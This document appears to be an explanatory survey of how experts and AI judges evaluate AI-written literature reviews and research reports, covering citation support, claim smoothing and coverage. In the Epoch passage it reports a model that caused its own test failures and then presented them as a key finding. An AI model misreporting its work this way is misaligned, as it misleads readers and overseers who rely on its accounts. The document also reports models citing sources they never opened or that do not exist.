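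Using more computation did not reliably produce a better review. The agents used about 15 times as many tokens per review as the standalone language models and had higher ratings on average. But GPT-5.2 was rated higher than Sonar Deep Research with about an eighth of the tokens, and Claude Opus 4.5 was rated higher than OpenAI Deep Research with less than a tenth.

### Recognisable surveys and the choice of human text

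Zhao and colleagues don't explain where the human drafts came from, but the most likely source is the published surveys that supplied the topics. If so, some evaluators probably recognised them, because each survey had more than 50 citations and the evaluators worked in the same area. Evaluators could also have found the survey by searching for the topic to check coverage. Recognising the survey would break the blinding, and an evaluator who knew it had passed peer review and been widely cited could well favour it. The researchers don't appear to have asked the evaluators about this. If they had asked after each comparison whether the evaluator had seen either text before, they could have repeated the analysis without those cases.

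Using published surveys could also help the AI systems. A model's training data may have included the survey, or an agent may have found it online and borrowed its structure. Nobody has measured either effect, so it isn't clear which way the result would move without them.

A highly cited survey is a demanding standard, whether or not it is recognised. It usually takes several specialists months to write, and its citation count places it among the more successful surveys. AI-written reviews that score 23.0% against such surveys could still do much better against ordinary reviews.

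*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison, used a lower standard. Experts compared AI answers to research questions with short answers that other experts had written for the study. They preferred the answers from OpenScholar, a system that searches scientific papers, 70% of the time when it ran on GPT-4o and 51% of the time when it ran on a small model with 8 billion parameters. They preferred answers from GPT-4o without the search system 32% of the time. The result probably reversed in LitReview Arena because a successful survey is harder to beat than a short answer written for a study. AI writing is unlikely to have got worse, since GPT-5.2 is a much stronger model than GPT-4o.

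### When an LLM judge rated the same drafts

Expert judgments are expensive, so Zhao and colleagues tested whether an LLM judge could replace them. They gave 500 of the comparisons to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, and calculated ratings from its choices. The human drafts ranked eighth out of ten in these ratings.

| Writer of the draft | Experts' rating (rank) | LLM judge's rating (rank) |
|---|---|---|
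| People | 1,669 (1) | 310 (8) |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,449 (2) | 2,490 (1) |
| Sonar Deep Research | 1,286 (3) | 2,096 (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,136 (4) | 1,068 (4) |
| Qwen Deep Research | 1,117 (5) | 1,370 (3) |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 874 (6) | 761 (6) |
| Qwen3-235B | 836 (7) | 923 (5) |
| Grok 4 | 799 (8) | 521 (7) |
| GLM 4.6 | 434 (9) | 251 (9) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 (10) | 165 (10) |

The two rankings are nearly the same for the nine AI systems (Spearman's ρ = 0.97), but adding the human drafts lowers the correlation to 0.64. (Zhao and colleagues report 0.467, perhaps because they used only the experts' votes on the 500 sampled comparisons.) The judge would therefore have worked well for identifying the best AI system but very poorly for determining whether any of them matched a person. A developer who tested it only on AI drafts would not have found this problem.

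Zhao and colleagues suggest that the judge mistook fluent, model-like prose for quality. They also argue that it handles coverage adequately but fails at tasks that need synthesis, such as judging structure. Their figures for individual pairs don't fit this second explanation well. On research suggestions, the judge agreed with the experts more often (62.0%) than the experts agreed with one another (55.6%), and on claim support the two rates were almost equal. The judge's agreement with the experts fell furthest below their agreement with one another on coverage (58.6% against 83.3%) and overall utility (60.6% against 86.1%). These comparisons are approximate because the scoring gave the judge half credit whenever an expert had chosen neither draft.

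A second model, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with Qwen on 74.7% of claim-support judgments, but Qwen agreed with the experts on only 55.4%. Two LLM judges can share the same bias, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

To improve the judge, Zhao and colleagues built LitJudge, which shows the model some expert-labelled examples before each decision. The examples include up to three earlier comparisons of drafts with a similar structure, three of drafts on similar topics, and three research suggestions from human drafts. For overall utility, LitJudge raised Qwen's correlation with the experts' ranking from 0.467 to 0.792. Randomly chosen examples raised it to 0.634, so about half of the gain came from seeing any examples. Newer models had higher correlations without LitJudge and improved further with it, GPT-5.4 from 0.770 to 0.952 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.809 to 0.976.

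It isn't clear how much LitJudge learned about quality. The original judge's main error was that it ranked human drafts near the bottom, and some of LitJudge's examples come only from human drafts, so it may have learned partly to recognise human writing and rank it higher. Testing it on human reviews that experts consider poor would help to show how much it favours human writing regardless of quality.

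### Specialists who wrote the human texts themselves

Researchers can avoid using famous surveys by commissioning new texts. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) asked ten specialists each to write a 200–300-word summary, with about ten references, on a clinical question such as how to treat cluster headache. A system that searches PubMed, the main index of medical research, answered the same questions with three different models. Each specialist then judged all four summaries for five questions other than their own. They scored correctness, completeness and conciseness by starting each at 10 and subtracting a point per flaw, then rated usefulness separately.

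| Writer | Correctness | Completeness | Conciseness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 9.14 | 8.86 | 9.52 | 8.14 |
| Claude Sonnet | 9.12 | 8.40 | 9.52 | 7.34 |
| GPT-4o | 8.16 | 8.26 | 8.76 | 6.60 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.56 | 7.86 | 8.48 | 6.12 |

Evaluators chose the specialists' summary as their favourite in 26 of 50 evaluations, about twice as often as expected by chance with four summaries to choose from. None of the differences between the specialists and Sonnet was statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the two were equal. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in usefulness runs from about 0 to 1.6 points in the specialists' favour. This interval treats the 50 ratings as independent, although they came from ten people.

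Deducting points for flaws also misses much of what makes a summary good, since a bland list of correct facts can score 10. In their comments, the specialists praised summaries that interpreted the evidence as a clinician would, gave doses, cited landmark trials and anticipated what a reader might ask in clinic. They complained about sentences that seemed pasted from abstracts. The AI system had retrieved only abstracts, while the human writers could draw on full papers and an average of 21.9 years' medical experience, so the gap partly reflects the text available to the system. The summaries date from early 2025.

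The blinding was far from complete. The evaluators identified the human summary 32 times in 50, against 12 or 13 expected from guessing. Some AI summaries were recognisable by their claims to be systematic reviews. Human summaries had typos, including a recommendation to inhale "100%" without the word "oxygen". The same questionnaire asked for the favourite summary and for the human one, so a guess about authorship could have influenced the preference. But the two answers sometimes differed. One specialist correctly identified the human summary but thought GPT-4o's might be more useful because it gave dosing ranges. The best check on this influence would be which summary evaluators preferred when they guessed wrong, but Lozano and colleagues don't report this.

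### Physicians with and without blinding

Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, asked five hospital physicians to rate answers to clinical dilemmas in two stages. In the first, the physicians put 25 dilemmas from their own practice to GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, and rated the 75 final answers knowing which tool had written each. In the second, they submitted 25 new dilemmas. Researchers put these to the same three tools, and a person wrote a fourth answer to each without AI help. The physicians rated all 100 answers without knowing their source.

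The median rating of the AI answers was 4 out of 5 in both stages, but blinding was not the only thing that changed between them. The dilemmas were different, researchers rather than physicians questioned the models, and all the answers now had a similar layout, length and style. Any of these changes could have hidden an effect of knowing the source. To isolate that effect, the researchers would have had to show the same answers to two randomly chosen groups of physicians and tell only one group where the answers came from.

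The comparison between human and AI answers is sounder, because it was blinded and used the same dilemmas. Physicians rated the human answers higher for reliability, new information and clarity, though the overall medians were equal. This evidence is still weak, because the researchers tested eight qualities and the smallest p-value, 0.010, is above the threshold set by the usual correction for eight tests (0.05/8, or about 0.006). In addition, trained researchers wrote the human answers, not specialists in the patients' conditions.

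The physicians were about equally satisfied with GPT-o1 and OpenEvidence, even though about 65% of GPT-o1's citations were to works that didn't exist and none of OpenEvidence's were. Evaluators' preferences are therefore no substitute for checking a text's sources, even when the evaluators are doctors asking about their own patients.

### Judging an AI review without a human one beside it

In some studies, experts compare an AI-written review with what they would expect a person to write. In *AI-Assisted Tools for Scientific Review Writing*, Silva, Gouveia and colleagues (2025) generated five reviews of research on Langmuir and Langmuir–Blodgett films, which are layers one or a few molecules thick. They sent the best one, based on 137 papers, to nine experts in the field with an evaluation form like those journals use. All nine called it a good starting point with appropriate coverage, and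 eight thought it better than a first draft they would expect from a student or postdoctoral researcher. The experts' recommendations ranged from minor to major revision, and they criticised its dated, unattractive figures and lack of emphasis on some important topics.

This is useful evidence that specialists would work from such a draft, but weak evidence of how the draft compares with human writing. The experts had no student draft to compare it with, and each may have imagined a different one. Silva and colleagues don't mention trying to hide that a machine had written the review. They also chose the best of five versions themselves, so the experts' verdict doesn't apply to a typical output. Silva and colleagues themselves judged that none would meet the standards of a prestigious journal, mainly because the reviews lacked critical analysis.

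Epoch AI writes down what it expects of its staff and grades AI work against those expectations by hand. Its October 2026 test gave six models 11 tasks, which Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe as ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The leading models averaged 65%, but Hong and colleagues explain that this doesn't mean they did 65% of the work, since they may have met mostly the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of its test runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, which a reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed.

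The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work that calls for judgment. Claude Fable 5.1 was shown many examples of Epoch's style and asked to design a graphic, but it included too much information, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple chart. In the follow-up test, Hong found that even the two models ranked highest on Epoch's index of benchmark scores did not meet the employee standard.

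## Checking whether the sources support the claims

An evaluator checks a report's sources by tracing one claim at a time back to its evidence, which ordinary readers seldom do. The work is slow, and even specialists working alone miss many errors.

### From a claim to a verdict

The evaluator first picks a claim that evidence could settle, which rules out headings, opinions and forecasts. In *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues favoured claims that were central to a report's conclusions and claims that an automatic checker had flagged as wrong. Peer reviewers also concentrate on what seems most important. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 reviewers for leading conferences, half of them AI researchers. The reviewers mainly looked up citations used to justify a paper's novelty or compare it with rival methods.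 They tended to skip the background section and to trust a citation unless something looked wrong. One thought that only three to five of a paper's hundred citations might matter. Another said that 90% of citations can't be verified by a reviewer who doesn't know the field well.

Next, the evaluator works out which citation belongs to the claim. A citation at the end of a paragraph may cover the last sentence or the whole paragraph, so evaluators need a rule before they start. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applied such a citation to every uncited sentence before it in the passage. Under that rule, a sentence can fail because it is checked against a source that was cited only for a later sentence.

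The evaluator then confirms that the source exists by comparing the cited title, authors and year with those of the real publication. Invented references also appear in published research. Fang and colleagues cite a count of about 300 affected papers among 17,000 from three language-technology conferences. A dead link doesn't prove that a source is invented. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) could not download about 15% of the pages that AI search systems had listed as sources, because the pages were missing or behind a paywall.

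Finally, the evaluator finds the relevant passage and decides whether it supports the claim fully, partly or not at all. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of partial support. An agent wrote that the accounting firm PwC would invest $1 billion in AI over three years, roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited a PwC press release. The release confirms the $1 billion but doesn't include the percentage.

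Most failures occur at this last step. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on research questions and had an LLM judge score the citations. For the leading models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but only 39–77% of citations supported the facts in the claim. As the limit on tool calls (searches and other actions) rose from 2 to 150, factual support fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4, while the rates of working links and relevant pages stayed high. The exact rates are uncertain because the judge marked unclear cases as failures and the researchers reviewed only 50–100 of its decisions. Newer models have also surpassed the ones tested. Still, an evaluator who only confirms that a link opens on a relevant page will miss many unsupported claims.

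A source may be out of date, so the evaluator also has to check the claim against the wider literature. Huang and colleagues discuss the claim that medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) doesn't raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. A 2011 study supports it, but newer studies with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease.

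### Precision and recall on ten claims

Suppose an evaluator checks ten claims that have 12 citations between them.

| Claim | Citations | What the evaluator finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Full support |
| 2 | 2 | Full support from each |
| 3 | 2 | Each supports a different half of the claim |
| 4 | 2 | Full support from one, none from the other |
| 5 | 1 | Full support |
| 6 | 2 | Both support the same half of the claim |
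| 7 | 1 | On topic, but no support |
| 8 | 1 | The source doesn't exist |
| 9 | 0 | – |
| 10 | 0 | – |

Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claims. Of the 12 citations, five give full support, four give partial support and three give none. Precision is therefore 75% (9/12) if partial support counts and 42% (5/12) if it doesn't.

Citation recall is the share of claims that are fully supported by their cited sources. Claims 1 to 5 have full support, so recall is 5/10, or 50%. An evaluator who judged each source separately would count claim 3 as unsupported and get 4/10, or 40%. One who excluded claims 9 and 10 because they have no citations to check would get 5/8, or 63%. A published figure for either measure is therefore hard to interpret without the scoring rules.

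Neither measure shows how many of the claims are true (claim 9 may be correct) or what the report has left out.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used precision, which they call citation accuracy, to compare nine systems as they stood on 27 August 2025. They put 303 questions to the systems, split each answer into statements and had an LLM judge decide which listed sources supported which statements. They also measured thoroughness, the share of all supporting links between statements and sources that the answer cites. This differs from recall. In their worked example, four of seven citations are correct, so accuracy is 57%. There are ten supporting links in total, and the answer cites four of them, so thoroughness is 40%.

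| Deep-research agent, August 2025 | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Relevant statements no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| YouChat | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and some are doubtful. The abstract of *DeepTRACE* gives the range of citation accuracy as 40–80%, which fits the 40.3% for Gemini in the paper's text but not the 50.3% in its table. The Perplexity figures are also hard to reconcile, because they imply three or four correct citations in an average report but almost no relevant statements with any support. The judge's decisions correlated at only 0.62 with human labels on 100 checks.

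### How well experts check claims alone

*DeepFact*, published in March 2026, is the most careful test of whether experts can do this work. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students in five fields, from control theory to public health. Each student had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in the area of their questions. The researchers chose students over professors because the professors in a pilot were often less familiar with the fine details.

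Each expert wrote six research questions, and three deep-research agents answered them: OpenAI's, Google's and an open-source one. The expert then chose the three reports they felt most confident verifying, one from each agent. The test set contains 15 reports, so there were apparently only five experts. The experts knew that some of the claims were hidden tests and that they had to pass these to receive full pay.

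To make false test claims, the researchers altered real sentences from the reports. In one, they credited two studies with each other's findings about antibiotic resistance in soil. In another, they changed a resistance gene's frequency from about one in 1,000 bacterial cells to one in 300. In a third, they changed persistence from one of several factors in language learners' listening scores to the primary factor. For true test claims, they chose narrow statements with citations and checked them against the source. The experts later saw the answers and agreed with 99.3% of them.

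Working alone, the experts labelled 87 of the 143 test claims correctly (60.8%). The researchers had altered 120 of the claims to be false, so an expert who called every claim unsupported would have scored 84%.

The score therefore mainly measures missed errors. The experts made 56 mistakes, and only 23 test claims were true, so they must have accepted at least 33 false claims, and as many as 56 if they judged every true claim correctly. That means they missed between 28% and 47% of the planted errors, assuming that either "contradicted" or "inconclusive" counted as catching one. This is a poor result for specialists checking reports on their own questions, particularly as they had reported high confidence in their answers.

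The 60.8% score on the hidden tests doesn't measure accuracy on ordinary claims, most of which are true. Excluding the altered claims, 27.0% of the test set was unsupported. An expert who caught 53% of errors and accepted every true claim would score 60.8% on the hidden tests but judge about 87% of claims correctly in that mix. Studies like this should report separately how many errors evaluators catch and how many true claims they wrongly reject. The 27.0% also doesn't apply to whole reports, because the sample favoured important and risky claims.

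Adding more evaluators may not help much. In the pilot, evaluators checked more slowly and less accurately when their speciality differed even slightly from the report's topic. For example, a researcher who trained language models by reinforcement learning struggled with a report on how such models retrieve documents. Second evaluators whose speciality didn't quite match also tended to defer to the first, which raised agreement without improving accuracy. Evaluators also became less attentive over long sessions.

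### Experts ruling on an AI checker's evidence

Huang and colleagues then changed the experts' task. In their Audit-then-Score procedure, an AI checker examines every claim the experts have labelled. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it provides reasons and evidence. The expert compares these with the support for the current label and changes the label only if the checker's case is stronger. The experts didn't know how good each checker was, and the researchers told them that both the checkers and their own earlier labels contained mistakes.

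The researchers ran three such rounds, each with a stronger checker. The first used SmolAgents, a general-purpose agent, and the other two used the team's own DeepFact-Eval. It reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents and summarises them. It then asks detailed follow-up questions about each document, because a summary may omit the detail needed to judge the claim.

| Round | Checker | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on test claims |
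|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| Audit 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| Audit 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| Audit 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The three audits together took about half as much time as the original labelling. Each audit covered fewer claims, and the time per claim also fell, to less than a third of its starting level by the last two rounds. The whole project, including a separate set of computer science reports that the team labelled itself, took more than 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, an average of at least 25 minutes per claim.

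Experts don't have to rule on every dispute. Huang and colleagues recalculated the results as if the experts had considered only a random share of the disputes in each round. Accuracy after the third audit would have been 89.5% with three-quarters of the disputes and 85.3% with half.

The researchers also tracked how the experts' answers changed. Their percentages match the first audit and are given in the table as numbers of test claims.

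| Expert alone | Checker | Expert after the audit | Share | Test claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% | 4 |

Experts accepted the checker's correction in 32 of the 40 cases where it was right and they were wrong, and were misled in only 4 of the 23 cases where it was wrong and they were right. Working alone, the experts were right on 61% of the claims, but they reached 80% when they judged the checker's evidence. The checker alone was right on 73%, so the experts were doing more than copying it.

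The study can't show how much of the improvement came from the checker's evidence and how much came from experts reviewing the claims a second time. They might have corrected some mistakes without help. A second group that reviewed the same claims twice without the checker would have separated the two effects.

### Shared blind spots

If the expert and the checker overlook the same error, neither raises a dispute and the wrong label stays. This happened with 16 test claims in the first audit, and the experts corrected none of them.

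Huang and colleagues recognise the danger, and also warn that repeated revisions could gradually fit the labels to how the checkers search and reason. As safeguards, they will use hidden test claims to detect a fall in accuracy, and experts will re-examine the labels once revisions have changed more than 5% of them.

In the first audit, the experts were wrong on 56 of the 143 test claims and the checker on 39. Both were wrong on 16 claims, close to the 15 or so expected if their mistakes were unrelated (56 × 39/143), which is somewhat reassuring. Using a different checker also helps. Only 13 test claims still had the wrong label after the third audit, so at least three of the 16 had been corrected by then.

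But this evidence covers only errors the researchers knew how to plant. A natural error may be harder to notice because the literature repeats it. In one case, DeepFact-Eval accepted a claim about AI models trained to score long texts because the cited paper described earlier work as proposing such a model. A human evaluator checked the earlier work and found that it had only used existing models as judges. Someone who read only the cited paper would have made the same mistake, and no hidden test would have revealed it. Having the same experts re-examine claims is also a limited safeguard, since they have already seen the checkers' arguments. Experts who are new to the claims and don't see those arguments would provide a stronger test.

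### Conclusions that are too simple

Some errors are easy to miss because part of the evidence supports the claim. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied one common kind, the smoothed claim, in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. A smoothed claim is a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence. At least some of them partly support it, but it is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows.

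They describe three patterns:

- **Unsupported combination.** A report recommended three techniques for making a large model faster and claimed that together they would prevent delays. Each had worked in particular settings, but the evidence didn't test them in combination.
- **Wider scope.** A report described models based on self-attention as needing far fewer parameters and being less prone to overfitting, which means learning quirks of the training data. Some had done well with less computing power in particular comparisons, but many are as large as their rivals and overfit more when data is scarce.
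- **Premature certainty.** A report claimed that a method of training on data from several institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between their data. The method reduces the problem, but performance still falls as the differences grow.

People also cite sources for claims they don't support. Fang and colleagues describe a short letter from 1980, which stated that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction. Later authors often cited it as evidence that opioids aren't addictive. By 2017, fewer than 20% of the citations acknowledged that the letter applied only to hospital patients.

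To measure smoothing, Singha Roy and colleagues had one AI agent collect evidence for each claim from the report's cited documents and another search the same documents for limits, exceptions and contrary results. An LLM judge then scored the claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, and a score of 3 or more meant the claim was materially smoothed. On one set of research questions, the share of materially smoothed claims was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

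The judge may be too strict. Two people scored 73 of the claims on the same scale, and one of them gave a 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that the judge had scored that high. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the judge is unlikely to explain the whole gap between Sol and Gemini.

After finding a passage that supports a conclusion, a human evaluator can search the same source, and the others cited on that point, for evidence against the conclusion. The usual check stops at the supporting passage, so it would miss most claims that leave out conflicting evidence.

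### Sources the agent never opened

One reason for smoothing is that agents often cite pages they haven't opened. Singha Roy and colleagues examined the logs for 65 reports from each of two systems. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%), and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). In about two-thirds of the reports, neither system opened any of the pages it cited. Luna relied mostly on search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters (roughly 100 words), which leaves little room for a study's limitations.

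The researchers then gave each system the full text of the documents it had cited and told it to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of materially smoothed claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing the documents or the instructions alone helped much less. The new reports often kept the same main point but added the missing conditions.

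An evaluator can't tell from the finished report which pages the agent opened. If the system keeps a log of them, it can help the evaluator choose which claims to check. A broad conclusion based on a source the agent never opened is a good candidate.

### Mistakes passed from one agent to another

Many deep-research systems are made up of several agents. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. An error can enter at any stage and still appear in the report with citations to reputable sources.

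Hirsch and colleagues traced one such error in Nvidia's AI-Q. The searcher invented a commitment by the US Space Force to put tracking data on objects near the Moon into shared databases. The researcher repeated it in a note with the searcher's links, and the orchestrator summarised the note faithfully and kept the links. The resulting sentence cited real articles on the right subject, but none of them contained the commitment, so only a careful reading of the articles would have revealed the error.

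The team analysed AI-Q and two other open-source systems on 20 research questions, using an LLM judge. For each sentence, the judge looked for four types of error:

- The agent's input doesn't fully support the sentence.
- The sentence relies on information that arrived without a citation.
- The agent has dropped the citation altogether.
- The agent has kept only some of the citations the sentence needs.

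On 50 sentences, the judge's verdicts matched human ones 76% of the time.

Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. Low recall doesn't always mean that the claims were false. About 69% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were citation mistakes. In one, the researcher's note correctly cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders, but the orchestrator lost the citation when it paraphrased the note. The errors were more serious in TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model. Unsupported content made up 95% of them, often a precise statistic attached to a source that didn't contain it.

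Hirsch and colleagues attribute 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator. Yet the orchestrator made mistakes in only 30.9% of its sampled sentences, compared with 70.8% for the researcher. One explanation is that many of the researcher's notes never reach the report. Another is that the tracing method works backwards from the final report and stops at the first agent that made a mistake. If both agents got a claim wrong, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

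The searcher's extracts from single pages were the most reliable material in AI-Q, and only 3.8% of them contained mistakes. When the team gave the orchestrator these extracts instead of the researcher's notes, citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% on 50 questions. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, but that gain is less certain because each figure has a standard error of about 4 points.

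## Checking what a report leaves out

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs note in *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) that an omission leaves nothing in the text to inspect. The evaluator therefore has to compare the report with an outside standard, such as a list of expected points, a published survey or an expert's knowledge of the field.

Dejl, Barry and colleagues note in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) that it is practically impossible to draw up a definitive list of the facts an answer should contain, so they measure coverage against a chosen collection of texts. If that collection lacks an important study, an answer is not penalized for omitting it.

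### Listing the expected points first

Before opening the report, an evaluator can write down what a good answer needs. This is harder afterwards, because the report's outline can start to look like the outline of the subject. The evaluator first notes the question's scope, such as the period, places or patients it covers. They then list the findings, disputes and methods a good answer should include, and mark the essential ones. While reading, they record each point as correct, wrong or absent. If the report makes a good point that isn't on the list, they note it separately, because adding it to the list would favour that report.

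Evaluators who share a list need a written definition of "essential". In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had AI models grade how much it would matter if particular facts were missing from notes of medical consultations. Two models barely agreed without written definitions (a kappa of 0.18). Agreement was higher with definitions (0.66), but that test used a different pair of models and more facts. Two clinicians who applied the same definitions matched the models' grades in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away.

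A list's main weakness is that it contains only what its writer knows or can find. Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026), in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, call this the "bias of ignorance". Unlike someone who considers a paper and wrongly rejects it, someone who never came across it doesn't know that anything is missing. Two people from different parts of the field can reduce the problem by writing separate lists and merging them.

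### A report with 90 references and six missing points

Suppose the list has 20 necessary points and a report covers 14 of them, or 70%. It cites 90 papers, 62 on four popular points and 28 on the other ten. Removing half of the 62 could still leave all 14 points covered, and adding 30 more papers on the popular points would bring the total to 120 references without covering anything new. An evaluator who checked only that each reference was genuine and relevant would not notice the six missing points.

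The 70% also doesn't show which points are missing. Suppose five of the 20 points are essential and count three times as much as the others, so the maximum score is 30. If the report misses three essential points and three minor ones, it scores 18/30, or 60%. If it misses six minor points, it scores 24/30, or 80%. Even a weighted score can look acceptable when one omission makes the report unusable, so the evaluator should list the missing essential points alongside the percentage.

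### Comparing the references with a published survey

A published survey can serve as a standard because specialists have already chosen the papers. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from 100 peer-reviewed surveys. For each survey, a language model wrote a request that the survey would answer. The requests ranged from a single sentence to a detailed brief, and each included a cutoff date and an instruction not to cite the survey. Software then compared the titles of the papers in the agent's report with those in the survey's reference list.

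In this test, precision and recall measure overlap between reference lists, not whether sources support claims. Reference precision is the share of the report's references that the survey also cites, and reference recall is the share of the survey's references that the report cites.

| Agent, July 2025 | References per report | Reference precision | Reference recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 9.89 | 38.5% | 3.3% |
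| Gemini Deep Research (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 32.42 | 14.5% | 3.6% |

The recall figures are very low, partly because the surveys cite 153 papers on average. A report with ten references could reach only about 6.5% even if every one matched, and Gemini's limit was about 21%. Gemini's reference lists were more than three times as long as OpenAI's, but they matched only about five of the survey's papers, compared with about four for OpenAI. Li and colleagues treat recall as secondary because surveys often cite several papers for the same or overlapping statements. Newer models have since surpassed both the Gemini and OpenAI systems.

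This comparison is easy to run and repeat, but it penalises a report that makes different, equally good choices. Suppose a survey on the topic of the earlier example cites 150 papers. Report A is the one with 90 references. Report B has only 40, including several strong studies that appeared after the survey and others that establish the same points as the papers it cites.

| | Report A | Report B |
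|---|---|---|
| Papers cited | 90 | 40 |
| Papers the survey also cites | 30 | 8 |
| Reference precision | 33% | 20% |
| Reference recall | 20% | 5% |
| Necessary points covered | 14 of 20 (70%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |

Report B covers more of the subject but does worse on both measures of overlap. The cutoff dates in *ReportBench* avoid the problem of newer papers, but equally good alternatives remain a problem. A one-sentence request also leaves the scope open, so an agent may reasonably cover subtopics that the survey's authors left out.

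Lahlou and colleagues collected 280 papers on how food systems become more sustainable. Two researchers agreed on the 31 most relevant, Claude picked its own 31, and only six papers appeared in both sets. Two random selections of that size would share 3.4 papers on average, so the overlap was not much better than chance. Lahlou and colleagues see this as a sign that the model favours mainstream work. But the two researchers' relevance ratings also agreed only modestly before they discussed them (a kappa of 0.31), and no second human team made a selection for comparison. Some of the difference may therefore arise because relevance is hard to define precisely.

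Expert texts can also have gaps. Fox and colleagues used AI models to compare 98 clinician-written consultation notes with the transcripts, and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The notes came from two collections, and in the larger one, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies. Some of those omissions may have been sensible, since a good note is concise, but the notes were not a complete record. An evaluator can rely less on any one text by comparing several surveys. A paper that most of them cite is more likely to be necessary than one that only one cites.

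### Checklists drawn from expert surveys

Checking a report against a list of a survey's content allows the report to make the same point as the survey but cite a different paper. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSynth-Eval*, had a language model draft checklists from published surveys, mostly in computer science. Six experts edited the checklists and kept 96 of the 322 draft tasks. Each remaining task has about 200 checklist items, such as a representative method or an important dataset.

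About a third of the items concern organisation, for example whether the report sorts methods into particular categories. Because authors can reasonably organise a subject in different ways, the request tells the system which categories to use. Human evaluators likewise shouldn't mark down a report for lacking a table or classification that nobody requested.

An LLM judge gives each item 1 if the report covers it correctly, 0 if it is absent and −1 if the report gets it wrong. The researchers group the items and set a threshold for each group, since a good report needn't include every detail:

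group score = min(1, sum of item scores / threshold)

Suppose a group of items lists ten methods and has a threshold of eight points for full marks. A report with seven methods correct, one wrong and two absent scores 7 − 1 = 6 points out of 8, or 75%. A report with nine correct and one wrong scores 8 out of 8, so the score doesn't show its error. A report that gets eight correct but omits the two most important methods also gets full marks. Essential items therefore need their own group, where full marks require every item.

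The systems received the papers that each survey had cited, so a failed search can't explain their omissions. Qwen3-235B scored highest across all 96 tasks, at 35.5%. GPT-5.2 scored 37.0% on the 59 tasks where it returned a complete text. Precision was 93% and 95% respectively, so the low scores came mainly from missing content, not mistakes. Both models are now out of date, but the result shows that a system can have the right papers and still leave out much of what they contain.

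The original surveys scored 96.1% on checklists drawn from those same surveys. This shows that the judge can recognise the items, but not that a good report needs them. Someone who knows the field still has to decide which items are necessary. Other people can then do much of the checking, since annotators agreed closely on whether listed facts appeared in the *DRBench Pro* reports.

### Asking an expert what is missing

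An expert can notice a gap that isn't on any list. Saadi Lahlou knew of a relevant but less familiar theory, "arenas of development", which explains change through conflict and negotiation between interested groups. He didn't mention it to the rest of the team, to see whether a literature search that started from mainstream work would find it. The search missed it, and the researchers added it by hand. Similarly, an evaluator can write down a few less obvious works before reading a report, then check whether any of them appear.

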